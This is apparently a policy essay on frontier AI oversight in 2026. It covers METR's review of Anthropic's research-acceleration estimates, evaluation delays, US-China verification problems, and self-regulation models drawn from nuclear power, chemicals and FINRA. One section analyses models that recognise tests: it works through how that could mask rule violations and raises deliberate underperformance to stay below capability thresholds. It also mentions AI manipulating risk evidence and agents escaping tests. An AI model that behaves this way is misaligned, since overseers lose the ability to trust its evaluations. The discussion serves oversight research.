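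Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Four days before Anthropic's announcement, she concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers.

1. If computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
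2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12 times, but in informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa noted that colleagues disagreed. People who study this full time have not settled whether AI makes a researcher a few times faster or ten times faster.

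### What the August report left out

Anthropic published its own assessment in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagrees about how clearly those models fell short of the threshold.

Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but the company added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

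The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it was a poor guide for outsiders. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader would have assumed the company still had some way to go before reaching 2. Only the METR staff who had read the private version could point this out, and they published their review 16 weeks after the date it covers.

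An earlier review had a similar timing problem. In May, METR (2026) assessed a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". The corrections were useful, but the review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for ten weeks.

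Part of this delay comes from the reporting schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and since July a report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic then asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. Even if everyone met these deadlines, a new model could go without a full outside review for months.

### Google DeepMind's figures

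According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's top executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

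These statements may be compatible, though they sound contradictory. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much useful work while overall progress only holds steady. In July, Anthropic excluded that situation from its threshold. Alternatively, Kavukcuoglu may have been describing the weeks since the October report, or speaking loosely.

No outside team has published an assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's at Anthropic, so outsiders must rely mostly on Google DeepMind's own statements. They can't tell whether the two companies are progressing differently or measuring progress differently. Regulators who wanted to apply one threshold to both would first need a common measure.

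### What the public institutes can do

Three public bodies do most of the government work on testing frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. This table shows their resources as of 2023 to 2025, which may have grown since.

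| Body | Resources | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | None | Voluntary agreements, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at launch in 2023; more than 100 technical staff by 2025 | None | Voluntary, including some models before release |
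| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff by 2025, across all its work | Demands for information, fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Can require access to models on the European market |

The American centre's budget is tiny for the job. OpenAI may have spent as much on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so investigating one such incident could use up the centre's money for the year. The centre's legal position is also insecure, and the June testing order left the decision about which models are dangerous to the National Security Agency.

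The British institute has a strong technical team, but it can test only what companies agree to hand over, and a company in a dispute with it can stop cooperating. The EU AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, but its power applies to models on the market, and its staff also handle work unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

The same few specialists help both the companies and several of these bodies. METR works with the British institute, gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office, and has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Those companies have also given it access to models and free tokens. METR has openly criticised Anthropic, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The shortage of such specialists is a bigger worry. If Congress required audits of every frontier developer, the auditors would need many more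 teams like the one METR sent to Anthropic.

### How the delays compare

About ten weeks passed between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The last column of this table shows how many new models a developer would release during each process at that rate.

| Process | Time | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 months | 28 |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to enforcement | 12 months | 5 |
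| METR's review of the August report, counted from 15 July | 16 weeks | 1.6 |
| METR's assessment, from arrival to publication | 12 weeks | 1.2 |
| US government testing under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 0.4 |

The European figure exaggerates the problem, because companies released models much more slowly in 2021 and Fable 5.2 was a modest upgrade. The Commission's original proposal also had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, so the slow process at least gave them time to notice a new technology.

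Delays in evaluating models may matter more than the longer delays in passing laws. A law takes years to pass, but a duty to reduce systemic risk then applies to each new model without another vote, while evaluators have to redo much of their work each time. If a thorough assessment takes 12 weeks and a new model arrives every 10, a team that assesses one model at a time falls further behind with every release.

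Thirty days of government testing fits between two releases only because it is short. Even with staff inside the company, METR needed almost three times as long to form a view on the single question of whether AI was speeding up research.

### Models that recognise a test

More time would help evaluators less if their tests became less informative, which seems to be happening. Models soon complete nearly every task in a test, so evaluators have to keep writing harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

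The other reason is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic itself says this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

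Evaluators could lose much of the information their tests provide if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one situation out of ten when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects none of 100 test scenarios, the chance that it completes them without a violation is below 1 in 30,000. If it suspects 96 of them, only four can reveal a violation, and the chance of a clean result rises to 66 per cent. The evaluators would then probably report that the model is safe.

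It is pessimistic to assume that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and may behave the same either way. It might also suspect a test during ordinary work, and behave well there too. But to check any of this, evaluators would need to see how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, and such situations are becoming rare.

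A model that recognizes it is being tested could also do badly on purpose, so that it appears to be below a capability threshold it has crossed. Records of a model's real work are harder to distort in this way, which is another reason to give evaluators access to a company's internal data as well as its models.

### How outsiders could catch up

Some of the delay comes from overly specific rules. A list of required tests becomes outdated when models pass them all. If a rule instead requires a convincing argument for safety, a developer can use whatever evidence is best at the time. Anthropic now recommends this kind of requirement for the industry. But people can disagree about what is convincing, so a flexible standard needs a capable judge even more than a fixed test does. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

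Evaluators could also stay at a company permanently, as Amodei has proposed. A resident team would not have to spend the first weeks of each assessment learning how the company works and requesting data, and it could follow trends between reports. METR's estimate relied on comparing many models over time, which would be easier for a resident team.

AI can speed up evaluators as well as developers. METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic to analyse data. If AI makes a company's researchers and its outside evaluators both ten times faster, the evaluators need not fall further behind. But they would need models as strong as the ones the researchers use, and METR had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

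They would also have to trust those models. According to a note on Kwa's calculation, Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. That is a reasonable shortcut for an informal estimate of coding speed, but a bad one for a verdict on whether Claude is safe. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems at this level may produce much of the evidence in a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. An evaluator could reduce the danger by using another company's model and having people repeat a sample of the work, though this would use up some of the time saved.

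Evaluation would also speed up if delays held the developer back. METR's review arrived 16 weeks after the date it covered, but Anthropic could keep training and selling models in the meantime. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator has finished its review, so it has a strong reason to send complete evidence early. If a frontier developer could not start its next large training run until an evaluator had reported on the last one, it would have a similar reason to answer questions quickly and pay for more evaluators. However, it would fall behind any rival that did not have to wait.

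## Distrust between the United States and China

A law could make every American developer wait for its evaluators to report, but Chinese developers would carry on. President Trump and others who oppose domestic limits on AI often base their case on this. They are right that American law can't bind China, but the evidence on models and chips suggests the United States could tolerate more delay than they acknowledge.

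### Why governments are harder to bind than companies

If American companies agree on safeguards, Congress can write the agreement into law, inspectors can check compliance, and courts can fine companies that break it. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China. In the two-firm game, a large enough penalty keeps both firms careful, but no one can force a great power to pay one. A state can also leave an agreement it has signed, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

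Between the United States and China, the threat of retaliation has to deter violations in place of fines, and retaliation depends on each side noticing what the other has done. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its internal data but still redacted much of what they found most informative. A Chinese inspector who requested the same access would be asking to see trade secrets and perhaps military secrets, and American officials would probably assume the inspector was a spy.

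Governments fear that falling behind in AI could lose them a war, whereas a company would lose customers. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects could pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Armstrong and colleagues call this fear of a rival winning "enmity", and in their model it makes teams take more risk. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about losing control of AI.

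### How large the American lead is

On 13 September, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 starts from the same premise, that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance".

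The argument is strongest if the American lead is short. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the lead in research and development at a few months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both figures are rough because public benchmarks miss unreleased models. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

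Suppose American developers have a six-month lead and drop to half speed while Chinese developers keep going. China catches up after a year, in which American AI has made six months of progress instead of twelve. A gentler or sharper slowdown changes how long China takes to catch up, but American AI is still delayed by six months, because a country that slows down alone can give up only the lead it has. Amodei accepts this, and writes in a passage Shultz quotes that a slowdown should be "limited by the lead". But he also thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of a few months can't provide that much time, so his plan requires a longer lead or slower Chinese progress.

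China's AI progress might slow even without an agreement. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, American restraint would leave Chinese companies with less capable American models to draw on. If that slowed Chinese progress by a quarter in the same example, China would take two years to catch up, and the delay would double from six months to twelve.

Open-weight models give opponents of limits a better argument. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese companies had gained a large share of downloads from the American companies that once dominated. If Chinese models reach a dangerous ability six months after American ones, American safeguards against misuse protect the world for about six months.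 This limits what release rules can do, but it doesn't affect the case for rules about how American companies contain their own agents, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is just as harmful when a free Chinese model is available.

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who fear China will win misjudge Beijing's capabilities. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, until satellite photographs helped to show that the United States was ahead. The comparison fits computing power much better than it fits AI models, since the best Chinese models are close behind the American ones.

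### What chip controls do

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast.

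Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been one. Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little computing power, and that they have stayed close to American laboratories by exploiting loopholes in US export controls. Liang's statement is stronger evidence of the chip shortage than Anthropic's, because Anthropic benefits when its rivals can't buy chips.

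The chip export controls have evidently not stopped Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V3 rivalled some of the best models of its time with relatively little computing power, and the scarcity of chips may have encouraged that efficiency. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so any estimate of the controls' effect is a guess.

American chip policy also fits badly with the claim that every month of the lead counts. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the administration had not yet made major revisions to the export controls it inherited. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. If the American lead is secure enough to allow these sales, it would probably also survive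 a month's delay for safety testing.

### What China requires and promises

Chinese developers already face binding rules that American developers do not, though those rules mostly address a different problem. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 346 services had completed its filing process by the end of March 2025.

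An official technical standard for the assessment requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Its model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights. A separate rule has required labels on AI-made content since September 2025.

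The Interim Measures exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they largely do not cover what companies do with models internally. But Beijing can hold back a product until its developer has satisfied an official, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier under that system. Their progress weakens the argument that compulsory checks before release would make the United States lose its lead.

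China relies mainly on guidance and promises to address catastrophic risk. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised a year later, warns that AI might one day replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from people. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about risks, but they did not commit to pausing at any capability threshold. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has drafted a risk framework that does contain thresholds. Zhipu, which had also signed the Seoul pledge, still had no safety policy of its own in June 2026.

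China's international proposals combine safety with access to technology. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries and barriers in the AI supply chain, which include American chip controls. In July 2025 China followed it with an action plan and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. China would gain influence and perhaps chips from these proposals, so its motives are mixed, as Anthropic's are when it asks for tighter export controls. The larger weakness is that the call for "human control" does not commit developers to anything until someone specifies a test for it.

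### What the two governments have agreed

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within two days. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". To Beijing, that looks like a request to cooperate on safety while accepting that China will stay behind in AI.

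Official contacts between the two governments went better. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 officials discussed AI in their regular trade negotiations for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

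Trump and Xi met in Washington days later. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Chinese state media confirmed the channel, and that Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Xi sounds more cautious than Trump, but neither leader endorsed a slower pace.

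Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel between the two governments. Seven weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. Public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced any limit on AI development, apparently.

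Even a basic communication channel could be valuable. If American AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and a warning from Washington might prevent retaliation. Sending warnings would not slow either side's AI development, which is probably why the two governments could agree on a channel.

### Three levels of agreement

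In his September essay, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China and other authoritarian states by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that builds better versions of itself would be the hardest.

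| Agreement | What inspectors would have to check | Available methods | What a cheater would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | That models refuse to help, and that no state laboratory uses one that will | Questioning public models; very little for secret laboratories | A weapon that might also infect its owner's population |
| Shared testing before release | That the tested model is the one released, and that it showed its full ability | Digital fingerprints of a model's weights; joint tests or exchanged results | Weeks or months of earlier sales |
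| Speed limit on self-improving AI | How fast capability is rising inside companies | Counting chips, inspecting data centres and checking training records | Possibly a large and lasting lead |

Amodei asked the UN Security Council to back the ban on 23 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The United States and China already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. An AI ban would be no better at catching a state that cheats. It could do more about terrorists, whom both governments want to stop, because outsiders can test a public model's refusals by asking it questions. But users can remove the refusals from open-weight models, so a serious ban might require Chinese developers to stop publishing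 some of their best work.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* argues that the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons may depend more on how rival governments perceive each other than on what they can do. A government that suspects its rival of having a bioweapons programme may start its own, and a ban that nobody can verify would do little to reduce that suspicion. Regular contact between the two countries' biosecurity specialists might help more than the text of the ban.

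Some of the testing already happens without an agreement. The Wilson Center lists published US government evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint evaluation with Britain of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Open weights make Chinese models easier for Americans to examine than closed American models are for the Chinese. But nobody can recall published weights, so a test after publication comes too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading. If inspectors tested a model before release, the developer could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the weights change, so they could check that the released model was the one they tested. The two governments would also have to trust each other's examiners, or else share test questions that might reveal what they know about weapons.

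The speed limit poses a much bigger problem. According to ABC News, Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. That is plausible if both countries comply. But suppose the limit is twice the normal rate of progress and a country could reach four times the normal rate by racing. If it cheats for six months before anyone notices, it gains a year's worth of normal progress on its rival. If racing could only reach 2.2 times the normal rate, it gains about five weeks' worth. A country therefore gains the most from cheating when AI is improving itself very quickly, which is the situation the limit is meant for.

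Inspectors could hardly measure the pace of research directly, since even METR, working inside a cooperative company, could estimate it only roughly. Chips are easier to count. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can compare a sample of snapshots with the developer's records. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips had done forbidden work, and checking any one of those chips would reveal it, a random sample of 300 would expose the cheating about 95 per cent of the time, even if the country had millions of chips.

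That works only for chips on the register, which would not include smuggled chips or any that China made in secret. Export controls increase the demand for smuggling, which makes a speed limit harder to verify, but the United States could also offer to relax them in return for a limit.

### The comparison with missile treaties

Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which took a long time to build. They can also photograph data centres, but the pictures don't show whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An AI treaty would need inspectors on the ground, which the superpowers did not accept for their nuclear missiles until the late 1980s.

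The United States and the Soviet Union could also tolerate a small disadvantage. Once a country had enough missiles to survive an attack and strike back, a few more on the other side changed little. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point beyond which a small lead matters little. If Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins, there is no such point, and each side would have good reason to fear even a small breach of an agreement. If military advantage depends more on factories, soldiers and the number of AI systems a country can run, the comparison with nuclear weapons is much closer.

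Countries can also get around an agreement that measures the wrong thing. The first agreement on missile numbers, in 1972, froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries added thousands of warheads by fitting several to each missile. Kaplan similarly objects that a limit on pretraining loss would lead companies to put more effort into the kind of training it doesn't cover.

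The same agreement let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, which had advantages in bombers and warheads. A bargain over AI could be just as uneven, with China accepting less computing power in exchange for something else. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Threats could get China to negotiate, but they could also persuade it that the United States wants to hold it back whatever it signs.

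The 1972 agreement took two and a half years to negotiate. At the recent rate of one new version of Fable every ten weeks, Anthropic would release about 13 versions in that time.

### Whether the United States could slow down first

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a television interview that Shultz describes, he conceded only that the United States and China could probably agree to ban AI-assisted bioterrorism. The record so far mostly supports his view of what is feasible, since the incident channel is as limited in scope as that ban would be. But neither government appears to have proposed a slowdown to the other, so the record doesn't show that a broader agreement is impossible.

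Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without waiting for China. An American company with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's computing power could match that rival's research with under 30 per cent of its own computing power, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. The country would also keep its advantage in how much AI it can run. If China has 1 unit of computing power and uses half for research, it has 0.5 left for everything else. The United States has 9 units, so matching China's research would leave it with 8.5, or 17 times as much. That assumes American companies don't duplicate each other's work. If four of them each used 0.5 for research, the country would have 7 units left, still 14 times what China has left.

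Parrack adds that racing also causes delays, such as OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release, and that a lead is worth little if China can steal the model weights. A slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

Parrack considers the objection that China could weaken the advantage by pooling its computing power in one project. If the largest American company held a quarter of US computing power, it would have 2.25 times as much as the pooled project, and by the square-root rule its research would be only 1.5 times as fast. The argument also depends on the 9-to-1 ratio of US to Chinese computing power, which large chip sales to China would reduce.

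Some researchers think a slowdown of that length would be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his proposal, if China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

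Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes a similar case for a company pausing alone and resuming training if the others don't follow. A country could do the same with less information than a treaty requires. The United States would have to know what Chinese developers were doing in private to enforce a treaty. To decide when to resume, it would mainly need to know how close they were to catching up, and the US government already tests their published models. Those tests could miss a strong model that China kept secret, so the first slowdown should be much shorter than the US lead.

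## What nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking show about self-regulation

By the autumn of 2026 neither Congress nor talks with China had produced limits on frontier AI, and three American developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning a body to police their industry. They took the idea from stockbroking, where a private regulator supervises brokers and a public agency supervises the regulator. American nuclear operators and chemical companies have also tried to police themselves. The nuclear operators had considerable success, but the chemical companies did much worse, at least in the first decade of their effort.

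### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

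Roughly every two years, INPO sent a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to each plant. The team watched the operators for about two weeks and judged their work against that of the best plants in the country, a stricter test than compliance with the law. INPO then rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never saw the ratings, but at a closed annual meeting INPO showed all the chief executives how each plant had done, so the head of a badly run plant had to face all the others.

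Ratings also affected the premiums companies paid to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own to cover damage to their plants. The insurer also required INPO membership. Federal law ties the companies' finances together even more closely. If an accident harms the public and costs more than the operator's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

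After Three Mile Island, the utilities believed that one more serious accident at any plant could end the whole nuclear power industry. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that this shared fate made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) possible.

A company that shares a reputation with its competitors can still gain by cutting safeguards. Suppose ten firms share a reputation. A firm that cuts its safeguards gains 1 and adds a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost every firm 6. Its own expected loss is only 0.6, so it cuts. If all ten do the same, each gains 1 but expects to lose about 6. They would all be better off with an inspector who could impose an expected penalty above 0.4 on any firm that cuts. Their shared reputation therefore gives them a reason to create and fund that inspector.

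Peer pressure sometimes worked only with government backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly condemned the owner's management, and the company's two top executives left within months. The owner had tolerated INPO's criticism until the NRC's shutdown cut off its income from the plant.

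Later assessments are mostly favourable. INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. The NRC was also tightening its rules in those years, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. The commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, separate from the industry's lobbying group, but the oil industry set up its safety centre inside that group. The commission also warned that oil companies compete more than nuclear operators do and guard their technology more closely.

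INPO also missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up for years, and the NRC had not noticed it either. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often INPO makes such mistakes because its reports are secret. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them from a public interest group, partly to avoid discouraging companies from sharing information voluntarily. The secrecy probably makes operators more candid, but it means the public has to trust the NRC to act on what INPO finds.

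### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's crisis came in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members agreed to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and planning for emergencies. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which apparently never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

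Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that plants had to report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

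Chemical companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme. That alone doesn't show the programme failed, since these companies had the most to improve. But members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

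Companies choose whether to join, so members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this with data up to 2001, and found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about two thirds.

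The difference is probably due to who gets hurt. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest. The same would probably be true of AI companies. A standards body without penalties might help them build agents that don't damage the companies' own systems, but do little about a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen.

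In the mid-2000s, the association began requiring members to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems, and to publish some figures on their performance. That made it much harder to join, claim the label and do nothing. But the auditors certify that a company has sound procedures and follows them, which it can do while its emissions stay high. King and Lenox's data end before certification began, so their result applies only to the program without it.

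The 2023 White House pledges had much in common with early Responsible Care, including the lack of any penalty. The September 2026 accord is closer to the later version because it promises audits from the start. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump on how he expected the accord to work: "They're going to be policing each other." Nuclear operators did police each other, but they also had an inspector, ratings and a federal regulator that could close a plant.

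### How the stockbrokers' regulator gets its power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The brokers pay for it through fees.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gets its power from a 1938 amendment to federal securities law, which let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their members. Congress later made membership compulsory for almost any firm that trades securities with the public, so a broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to do that business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. It also hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and it can punish FINRA.

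The SEC has needed that last power. In the 1990s it found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to act against Nasdaq dealers who kept their margins wide at investors' expense. The dealers had too much influence over the body meant to supervise them. In 1996 the SEC censured the organisation, which agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. Without a public overseer, investors would have had to rely on the dealers' own association to investigate them.

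Courts also care whether a public agency oversees a self-regulatory body. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to have the final say over who may stay in business. An AI standards body with the power to keep a model off the market would face the same objection if no agency could review its decisions.

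### What Hassabis proposed

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, calls for a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as frontier-class. Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests about every quarter and eventually write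 secret ones so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

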